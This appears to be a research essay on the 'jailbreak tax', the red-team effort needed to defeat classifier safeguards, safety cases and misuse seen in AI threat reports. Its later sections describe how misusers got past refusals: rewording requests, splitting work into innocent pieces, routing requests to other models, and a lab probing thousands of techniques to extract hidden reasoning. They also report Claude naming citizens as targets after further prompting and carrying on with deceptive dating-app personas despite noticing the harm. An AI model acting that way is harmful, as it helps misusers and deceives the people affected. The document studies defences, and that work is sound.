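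But the trade-off isn't fixed. In Lu and colleagues' results, the two versions of ESD preserved unrelated concepts almost equally well, at 71.3% and 70.4%, yet the search revived the erased concept about half as often in the more widely retrained version. Task Vector and STEREO resisted the search equally, but Task Vector did less damage. Li, Li and colleagues report that *AEGIS* improves robustness while roughly maintaining or improving image quality. When the training update that protects other concepts conflicts with the erasure, AEGIS removes the conflicting part, much as SAVeR² does for safety training and reasoning.

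Damaging a model also doesn't guarantee that it has lost the knowledge. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) goes further and argues that the damage itself makes unlearning reversible. Over 50 unlearning runs, later fine-tuning could restore only what the model forgot after its performance on the retain set had worsened by about 0.1%. The paper attributes Deeb and Roger's results to the 5% loss they allowed.

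This seems to contradict the image results, where the most damaging methods were the sturdiest. The kind of test probably explains the difference. A generally damaged model resists prompts because it responds badly to all of them. Retraining repairs that damage and can bring back the forgotten knowledge too. Lu and colleagues did not retrain their image models, and Liu and Zhang retrained only ESD and UCE, which are not among the sturdiest. So it is still unclear whether gradient ascent or STEREO destroys a concept or just breaks the model in a way that a few minutes of training could fix.

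Some of the damage may also be hard to find. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that removing an entity, such as a person or brand, from a text model can damage its knowledge of other entities that share the same internal representations, even when they have no obvious connection. The usual checks miss this because they cover only the entity the developer meant to remove. The model often still answers questions about the other entities fluently but incorrectly.

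## What a poor answer costs an attacker

Someone who considers jailbreaking a model for help with a crime could also try textbooks, search engines, knowledgeable acquaintances or other models. Poor answers affect misuse by changing how the jailbroken model compares with those sources. Let q be the chance that the model answers a request, a the chance that the answer is right, V the value of a right answer to the misuser, and C the attacker cost of the request, meaning the time, skill and money it takes plus the risk of being caught. Then

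expected gain = q × a × V − C

A rational misuser uses the model only if the expected gain from doing so exceeds the expected gain from the next best source. Refusals and safeguard classifiers lower q and raise C. The jailbreak tax t lowers a from its baseline b to b × (1 − t).

The formula is useful for seeing how far quality has to fall before it should change anyone's decision, even though many criminals don't calculate like this.

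### A single question

Suppose a model has a baseline accuracy of 94% and an attacker gets an answer to 90% of requests. If the jailbreak tax (the proportional loss in accuracy) is 5%, the attacker gets a right answer to 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.95, or about 80%, of requests. If the tax is 80%, that share falls to about 17%.

| Result of a request | 5% tax | 80% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 80% | 17% |
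| Wrong answer | 10% | 73% |
| No answer | 10% | 10% |

Suppose that a right answer saves ten hours of work and that each request takes the equivalent of one hour. The expected gain is about 7 hours with the small tax and 0.7 hours with the large one. If searching the published literature takes three hours and succeeds half the time, its expected gain is two hours. The misuser would therefore do better with the model under the small tax and with the literature under the large one. The literature becomes the better choice when the tax exceeds about 65%. But if there were no decent alternative, using the model would still be slightly better than nothing, even with the 80% tax.

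The formula treats C as the same for every request, but much of the work of jailbreaking is done only once. If an attacker spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and uses it for a hundred answers, that is about four minutes per answer. Someone who copies a published jailbreak may spend almost no time at all. The jailbreak tax still applies to every answer, however many people share the jailbreak.

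Poor answers can also raise a misuser's risk of being caught. At the rates above, a misuser who recognises wrong answers and asks again needs about 12 requests to get ten right answers with the small tax, and 59 with the large one. If each request carried a 2% chance of detection, the total chance would be about 22% over 12 requests and 70% over 59.

The example also assumes that q and a are unrelated and that every answer is either right or useless. In practice, a jailbreak may succeed mostly on easy questions, and someone can still learn what to look up from a half-right answer.

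### A task of ten steps

Small losses matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose, again for illustration, that a task has ten steps, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them. With 94% accuracy at each step, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%. A jailbreak tax of 8% lowers accuracy at each step to 86.5% and the chance of getting all ten right to about 23%, a relative drop of 57%.

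If each step independently lost 8%, about six steps would produce the 40% average loss that Zhu and colleagues found in their preliminary agent experiment, though they didn't trace how individual errors spread.

The steps may be far from independent. If one misunderstanding decides whether all ten are right or wrong, the chance of overall success is the same as for a single step, so it falls by only 8%. A misuser also doesn't need the model for every step. Someone who already knows how to do seven of them relies on the model for only three, so their chance of success falls by 22% instead of 57%.

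OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safeguards. Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so the company places barriers along the chain and expects some to hold when others fail. If each of five barriers independently stopped half of all attempts, only about 3% would get through. But a jailbreak that works across a whole subject may defeat several barriers at once, in which case multiplying the chances overstates the protection.

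### Novices and experts

People usually correct the mistakes they notice, and novices and experts differ most in how many they catch. The next table extends the ten-step example by assuming the misuser catches and fixes a given share of the errors. The numbers are still illustrative.

| Share of errors caught | Success with no tax | Success with an 8% tax | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
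| None | 54% | 23% | 57% |
| Half | 74% | 50% | 33% |
| Nine in ten | 94% | 87% | 7% |

Lower answer quality barely affects an expert who catches nine errors in ten, apart from the time spent checking, but it cuts the already modest chance of success by more than half for a novice who catches none.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for significant uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Non-experts must be able to get accurate information reliably, because they usually can't check scientific claims themselves. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions they need answered. Its answers must be detailed, specific and correct. A jailbreak that produces fluent but unreliable text fails the first condition even if the model never refuses.

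Novices also have more to gain from a good answer, since experts already know much of the material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a rare comparison between models and the next best source. Non-experts who used leading models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), the success rate with a model would be 54%. A jailbreak would then have to reduce that rate by about 63%, back to 20%, before novices did no better with the model than with the internet.

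Lower-quality answers protect best against the people a good answer would help most. They do little to stop a trained chemist who uses the model to save time. The same is largely true of a novice who works with such a chemist or has another dependable way to check answers.

### Losses that misusers do not expect

A poor answer can deter only someone who expects it. Before trying a jailbreak, a misuser has to guess both q and a. If the model refuses, they know at once that they have no answer, but a convincing wrong answer may leave them still believing that the model is accurate.

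Suppose again that a novice asks the single question under the 80% tax, and that following a wrong answer wastes five hours. A novice who believes that accuracy is still 94% expects to gain about 7.2 hours per request, but actually loses about three hours on average, because 73% of requests produce a wrong answer that the novice will follow. The tax makes the attempt more likely to fail, which helps, but the novice still makes the attempt and may buy materials, harm bystanders or learn enough to do better next time.

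An unnoticed error can also cause an accident. A wrong instruction about a dangerous substance could injure the misuser or their neighbors. In cybercrime, faulty code is more likely to fail to run, so the misuser discovers the problem quickly and cheaply. Poor answers therefore delay misusers most in subjects where testing an answer is slow, expensive or dangerous.

In a public test of Anthropic's safeguards, an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic (2025) noted that a real misuser would have no such grader and could test an answer only by trying to follow it. The hours spent jailbreaking don't include that effort.

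People can also underestimate how well a jailbroken model answers. Someone who has read that jailbroken models produce nonsense may not try one, even if the newest model would answer well. This deterrence weakens as people learn that stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken.

### Effort needed against deployed safeguards

Developers and governments have measured the effort an attack takes mostly in hours of expert work. They employ red teams, groups authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses. These teams usually look for a universal jailbreak, which works on most or all of the prohibited questions in a subject.

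The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse questions in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. However, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it says the prohibited information they extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. It gives no accuracy figures, and its comparison of the two systems measured only whether the models complied.

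The institute also found that protection was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and safeguards against biological misuse were much stronger than those for most other subjects. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the same red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

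Anthropic has run larger tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, safeguards trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited content. In the first, 183 active participants tried for two months to get answers to ten prohibited questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. When the researchers required detail similar to that model's, no participant got answers to more than six.

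That prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version faced a week-long public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted about 3,700 hours of work by the 339 people who passed at least one question. Four answered all eight, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because the grader gave participants feedback and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

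In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier systems, using eight questions for each. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
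|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None |
| Final version, built for deployment | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version exposed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The ranking of the systems is still uncertain, partly because the difference could be due to chance. At the first-generation rate, the red team would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but would have found one or none about one time in nine. The tests also used different questions and rewards. Outside the reward programme, experts did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, although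 this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The time a successful attacker reports is a poor estimate of how much time an attack takes, because it leaves out everyone who failed. In the final test, the successful attack took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent more than 1,700 hours. Someone deciding whether to start doesn't know whether they will succeed. But a misuser who can copy the successful jailbreak needs much less time than either figure, at least until the developer blocks it.

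These tests all counted an answer with half the usual detail as good enough. That is a sensible margin of safety, but it means an attack marked successful in the table may still have produced a much worse answer than usual.

Attacker cost can also be measured in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost $58 for the weakest of four leading models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. These are costs for someone using FAR.AI's own tools, not market prices, and the higher figure means only that its tests found no universal jailbreak for less. The gap between models matters more than the exact amounts, because a misuser whom one model refuses can try another. If a competing model is almost as capable and much easier to jailbreak, high costs and poor answers on the best-defended model will not prevent much misuse.

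Better refusals can affect the formula as much as worse answers do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the chance of an answer fell from 41% to 8.5%. For a single attempt, this reduces the chance of a right answer as much as a jailbreak tax of 79% would. But the misuser can see a refusal and knows to try again or go elsewhere.

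### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

Stronger safeguards also block people who have done nothing wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in their sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers also needed 23.7% more computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later system refused 0.05% of harmless requests and needed about 1% more computing.

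The new design probably doesn't explain most of that fall in refusals. The first-generation classifiers refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic in the 2026 comparison, so the strictness of the settings must matter a great deal.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are most affected. Most people never ask about pathogens or software vulnerabilities, while a microbiologist or security engineer may do so every day. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe in their final system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

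OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they inconvenience harmless users. Users whose requests are blocked can retry them on a less capable model, so a legitimate user may get a worse answer because of the safeguards, without any jailbreak.

### How safety cases combine cost and uplift

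Developers can use a safety case to decide whether all this effort is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through one for an imaginary developer. The example covers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

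The developer first has a red team try to get a set of harmful requests answered. This gives a curve of the time needed to get past the safeguards for any number of requests. Experts then estimate how the chance of success grows with the time a novice spends, both with no AI model and with a model that has no safeguards. They also estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying. The yearly risk is

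R = n × D × ∫ p(τ) f(τ) dτ

where n is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(τ) is the chance of success after time τ, and f(τ) describes how the time that novices will spend is distributed. The uplift from the safeguarded model is R with that model available minus R with no model.

Safeguards enter the calculation as delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

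p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

The novice makes the same progress but takes E(r) days longer. Suppose 100 answers give a 10% chance of success and a novice can use two a day. Using all 100 takes 50 days without safeguards, or 100 days if getting past the safeguards adds another 50. If 30% of novices would continue for 50 days but only 5% for 100, the delay stops most of those who would otherwise have used all 100 answers.

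Poor answers can affect this calculation by changing the red team's curve. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. A poor answer gets a low score, so the red team has to keep working on that request. If poor answers doubled the extra time in the example from 50 days to 100, the novice would need 150 days in total.

This still leaves out much of what a bad answer does to a novice. In the main version of the method, red team members learn their score after each submission and can try again every five minutes, so a wrong answer barely slows them down. Clymer and colleagues describe a more realistic alternative that penalises wrong submissions heavily, since a real novice would lose time by acting on them. They didn't use it in the main version because it works only if the red team doesn't already know the answers. That is hard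 to ensure when testers see the same questions repeatedly, or when a developer uses safer substitute questions whose answers are online.

Clymer and colleagues also assume no loss of quality in the worst case. They define a universal jailbreak as one that gives the same response as unrestricted access. In a simulation where such a jailbreak suddenly appears, the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. With their example numbers, risk passes the limit three months later, so a developer that responds within one month would have time to fix the problem or restrict access.

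The method has other weak points. It assumes that a model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, that attempts are independent, and that novices ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs and say it works poorly for harms that need only a few requests. A wrong assumption about how long novices persist could change the result more than any plausible correction for answer quality.

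### Whether to count lost quality

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not rely on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing a model's ability, mainly because attackers can choose which jailbreak to use. The average loss over 28 jailbreaks doesn't reflect what an attacker would face if one of them works well and barely reduces accuracy. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute also found jailbreaks that left answers close to normal.

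Zhu and colleagues tested whether attackers must accept worse answers to get past stronger classifiers. In their strongest automated attack, versions that evaded the classifier better did not lower accuracy any more than the others.

The loss of quality is also an unreliable protection because the developer doesn't control it. A safety case that depended on it could fail suddenly if someone found a jailbreak that preserves accuracy, and the developer would have no way to make the answers bad again except by blocking that jailbreak. By contrast, the developer can retrain a classifier when someone gets past it.

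There is still a reasonable argument for counting the loss where researchers have measured it. Long tasks are central to the worst misuse scenarios, and strong models have shown their largest losses on these tasks. An estimate that ignores those losses may greatly overstate the risk from novices. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly. Ordinary users would share that burden through extra refusals.

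The two positions are closer than they sound. Zhu and colleagues object to discounting uplift "without evaluations on specific combinations" of models, jailbreaks and tasks, so their objection doesn't rule out a discount that such evaluations support. Choosing the right combination is harder. Suppose that three known jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy on some task by 2%, 30% and 60%. The average loss is about 31%, but if all three are equally easy to use, the relevant loss is 2%. A larger figure is justified only if the people in question can't use the low-loss jailbreak, for example because it needs expensive automation, and only until someone publishes it.

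Developers should assume that jailbreaking doesn't reduce output quality unless they have measured a loss on a realistic task, using the best jailbreak the misuser could plausibly obtain. They should repeat the measurement as new jailbreaks appear. They should include any measured loss in risk estimates for novices, but not for experts who can correct the errors.

Filtering and unlearning need separate treatment because their effect doesn't depend on how a request is worded. For these methods, the relevant measure is the resources an attacker needs to restore the knowledge.

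## What misusers are seen to do

AI companies' threat reports offer a partial check on the expected-gain formula. They describe operations the companies shut down, what the people behind them asked for and sometimes what they did after the model refused. The reports don't measure how accurate the answers were, so they are better evidence about refusals than about the jailbreak tax.

### Who appears in threat reports

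Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, political propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons and biology. Three OpenAI reports, published between October 2025 and June 2026, mostly cover hacking, scams and covert political campaigns.

Both companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. It has also analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That sample is much larger but still contains only people the company caught.

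This selection almost guarantees that successful deterrence goes unrecorded. Someone who asks for help with a crime, gets a refusal and gives up has done little that would prompt an investigation. The reports also omit the most careful misusers, because nobody detected them.

The companies also lose sight of an operation once it leaves their services. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), investigators could see a Russian-speaking criminal developing code but could not verify what the criminal did with it. Anthropic had to rely on public reporting and data from other platforms to follow propaganda after it left Claude.

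### After a refusal

At least 12 operations in the four reports ran into refusals or blocks, not counting attempts to copy the models themselves. The table sorts them by the main thing the misusers did next, though some did more than one thing.

| Response to the refusal | Operations |
|---|---|
| Reworded or softened the request | 3 |
| Split the work into innocent-looking pieces | 3 |
| Used another model, or went ahead without the one that refused | 3 |
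| Gave up | 0 |
| Not reported | 3 |

The zero results from how cases get into the reports, so it doesn't measure how often people give up. The other numbers are too small to rank the tactics, but they show that persistent misusers have used all three.

Misusers sometimes got everything they wanted by rewording their requests. Anthropic describes a user linked to Chinese municipal security who asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. The operator of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept building the same system.

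In another case, the refusal seems to have reduced the harm. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. After Claude refused, the propagandist continued producing propaganda but attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

People writing software usually responded to refusals by splitting up the work. The Russian-speaking criminal in OpenAI's 2025 report couldn't get malware by asking for it, so they asked for components that also have legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the group spread the work over smaller, later sessions. A weapons team in northern Yemen also hid its purpose and divided its work, and the safeguards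 blocked many but not all of its requests.

This tactic differs greatly from the jailbreaks that researchers have tested. A request for an ordinary piece of code needs no encoding or rewriting, and the model has no reason to refuse it, so the model should answer about as well as it would for anyone else. Laboratory measurements of the jailbreak tax may therefore be a poor guide to one of the most common ways around a refusal.

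A misuser who splits up a task has to know which pieces to ask for and how to put them together, and the model can't easily catch mistakes in a design it isn't given. OpenAI noted that many of the Russian speaker's requests required deep knowledge of Windows. The Yemeni team already had expertise in their hardware. Both cases fit the expectation that safeguards hinder novices more than experts.

Attempts to copy Claude are the closest parallel to a systematic search for jailbreaks. Anthropic normally hides the model's full written reasoning, which competitors want as training data. According to Anthropic, one AI lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find which ones revealed it. Most failed, but the lab then used the ones that worked in a much larger campaign. That campaign was so large that the search added almost nothing to the cost of each answer.

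### When the model doesn't refuse

Many of the published operations had no reported refusals because their requests looked ordinary. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, these characters talked with at least 25,000 users. The instructions resembled those for a normal role-playing product, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on.

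A model may also answer only in part, as OpenAI's newer safety training encourages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user in China who asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would monitor people's posts and flag harmful ones. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but offered no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI doesn't report whether the user tried again, went elsewhere or found the advice useful. Knowing this would help show whether partial answers discourage people more or less than refusals do.

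Users can sometimes remove the cautious parts of an answer themselves. In a Russian state-media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The warnings made the answer more accurate but less useful to a propagandist, so greater accuracy can lower an answer's value to a misuser, at least when the goal is to deceive.

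### Settling for a weaker model

One of Anthropic's biology cases comes closest to showing how a misuser responds to lower quality. A researcher outside the United States used Claude for several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise when a natural strain is dangerous, but it can also help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic does not claim the researcher meant harm.

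The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belonged to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to the safeguard classifiers that block such work on its stronger models. It estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical and much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been.

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Opus 4.6 averaged 68.8% under a jailbreak, and Sonnet 4 averaged 67.9% without one. A person who switched from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4 would have lost about as much accuracy as by jailbreaking Opus 4.6, without the work of finding a jailbreak. The scores come only from exam questions, but they suggest that using a less protected model can be the easier choice even when its answers are no better.

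The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the two models despite the weaker answers. But a trained scientist can check a weak model's work, and the case provides no direct evidence on novices.

Other misusers worked hard to get access to better models. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and used similar techniques to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed. Criminals also trade in stolen credentials for leading models, and one group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly served a different model.

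This demand suggests that misusers care about quality, but stealing access also lets the thief avoid paying for computing and makes the activity appear to come from the credential's owner. Some buyers of the fake Claude access may have been ordinary customers looking for a discount.

### Moving to other models

The clearest evidence that refusals lead people to use another company's model comes from a service for virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to the service, which served dozens of life scientists. Its developer knew that the refusals annoyed customers and had built a feature that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

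After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developer regained access within days. A new version of the software sent biology requests to more permissive models. One of its tests used requests that Claude normally rejects and failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described the job as reducing excessive refusals.

Scientists using the platform needed almost no effort to get around a refusal. They didn't have to find a jailbreak or even notice that a different model had answered. The answers may have been worse than Claude's would have been, but Anthropic doesn't compare the models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude still helped edit the written results.

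OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another operation that apparently went ahead after a refusal. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned and asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

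The refusal did not stop the campaign, but it is unclear whether another model replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports described hundreds of staff and Chinese open-weight models running on local computers, so people, a model, or both could have planned the campaign. The published plan and the finished campaign were similar enough to suggest that ChatGPT's help was never essential.

Misusers have also moved between American companies. OpenAI reported in 2025 that Anthropic had shut down a propaganda operation linked to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described operations that had used, or tried to use, models from both OpenAI and another American laboratory.

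However, using several models isn't always a response to refusals. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. It would probably have done the same if no model had refused anything. Counting operations that use several models would therefore overstate how much misuse refusals displace.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

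An open-weight model should be the obvious alternative for anyone tired of refusals. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of altered text models, but their count doesn't show how many people use them for harm. Researchers test these models, hobbyists want fewer refusals on harmless subjects, and many of the models may have hardly any users.

Some of the operations in the threat reports ran models on their own computers. In one, a consultant used Claude to help build a national surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform used local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work but not the platform. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write targeting software also connected that software to a local model.

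Both had access to local models and still chose Claude for the engineering. In June 2026, OpenAI reported two propaganda operations from China that used ChatGPT even though capable Chinese models were available. OpenAI said it could not determine why. The operators may have wanted better English, found ChatGPT more convenient or met too few refusals to bother switching. These cases are evidence against the idea that refusals have already driven serious misusers away from the leading hosted models.

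Misusers' choice between hosted and open-weight models may change as open-weight models improve. Anthropic warns that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when those answers contain little about either subject, without inheriting Claude's safeguards. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one Chinese company's copying campaign. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, and it gives no figures with the warning for how capable the copies are at dangerous tasks. But if the warning is right, the quality gap that keeps some misusers on hosted models will shrink.

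Developers of open-weight models can prepare for this by assuming that someone will remove the refusals, as OpenAI did in its 2025 worst-case study of gpt-oss. The jailbreak tax gives no protection in that case. The risk then depends on how much the altered model can do and how much that adds to what people can already get from other open-weight models.

### How much the help matters

Misusers gain something from models, or they wouldn't keep using them, but a threat report can't measure how much because it has no comparison group of similar people working without a model.

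In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive abilities. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, for example, mostly used them to write phishing messages and debug code a little faster. Less than a year later, Anthropic described a much larger effect. One French-speaking activist, using stolen credentials, broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations. In a separate criminal operation, hackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

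These accounts are compatible, because OpenAI asked whether the models offered anything new, while Anthropic considered speed, scale and depth. Anthropic agrees that the attacks were familiar. The models also improved between the two reports, and each company chose its own examples. So the practical benefit to hackers has probably grown, but the reports can't show by how much.

In Anthropic's analysis of banned accounts, high-risk misusers differed from low-risk ones in how well they coordinated the work of models and tools. Technical skill no longer separated the two groups. If that holds more widely, the difference between novices and experts may matter less in hacking than in biology. A model that can run its own code gets immediate feedback and can correct its errors, so a user who can't judge the code may still succeed.

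Better text may hardly matter for political propaganda. OpenAI found that a Russian network had generated seven posts with one prompt, and that six different accounts had published six of them. One post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Because the posts came from the same prompt, audience size probably explains most of the difference. A jailbreak that made such posts somewhat worse would do little to reduce their reach.

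The campaign against Takaichi also attracted little attention. None of the videos OpenAI found had more than four views. The lack of ChatGPT's help may not be the reason, since many propaganda campaigns that used leading models also failed to find an audience.

### Trials with novices

Randomised trials have comparison groups, though their participants aren't criminals. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

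A result like this doesn't rule out a benefit, though it is better evidence against a large benefit than against a moderate one. Suppose the two groups were the same size and 5% of novices would succeed without a model. A trial with 153 people would detect the improvement only about one time in five if models raised that share to 10%, but about four times in five if they raised it to 20%.

The UK AI Security Institute found that novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. That increase would raise a 5% success rate to about 20%, and an effect of that size would probably have shown up in the laboratory trial too. The two results suggest that models help novices more with writing a plan than with carrying it out, although the trials used different tasks and may have used different models.

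The difference makes sense because laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. A written answer can be correct and still leave out what an experienced person would notice at the bench. If so, the difficulty of the work provides some of the protection against biological misuse, and would do so even if every jailbroken answer were perfect. That protection may weaken, since the models in the trial are more than a year old and newer ones are much more capable.

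The trial compared people who had a model with people who didn't, but it didn't vary the quality of the model's answers, so it can't show how much a jailbreak tax would reduce a novice's chance of success. Researchers could test this by adding a third group that uses the same model under a jailbreak, or a version that makes errors at a known rate. They could use harmless laboratory tasks.

### Whether poor answers deter anyone

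No published study seems to have tracked what misusers do after getting a poor answer. The claim that bad answers discourage misuse therefore rests on the expected-gain argument, not on observation.

The Yemeni weapons team is a partial counterexample. The team used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, the team was using Claude again to try to work out why. Anthropic doesn't say whether an error in Claude's code caused the failure, so the case isn't evidence of how people react to bad answers. It does show that a failure doesn't always drive determined users away from a model that may have contributed to it. They may even use the model more, because it is also a convenient way to find the mistake.

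That team had a long-term project, expertise and probably outside support. A lone novice with little money might well stop after one expensive failure, and would be unlikely to appear in a threat report. The published cases are therefore fairly strong evidence that refusals alone don't deter organised groups, but weak evidence that refusals don't deter novices.

Companies already hold much of the data needed to improve on this. They could randomly sample users who received a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer to similar borderline requests, and report how many stopped, reworded the request or split the project into smaller requests. This would include users who gave up, whom threat reports leave out. Users who switched to another company would look the same as users who gave up, unless the companies compared their records. Anthropic and OpenAI already share some information of this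 kind. A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in Kenya.

Until someone publishes such figures, the safest reading is that refusals do hinder misusers, but unevenly. They forced some misusers to do more of the work themselves, accept a weaker model or build software to reach another one. In 2025, Anthropic called its safeguards "generally effective" but noted that criminals continually look for ways around them, and the later cases are consistent with both statements. The number of people these safeguards stopped altogether is unknown.
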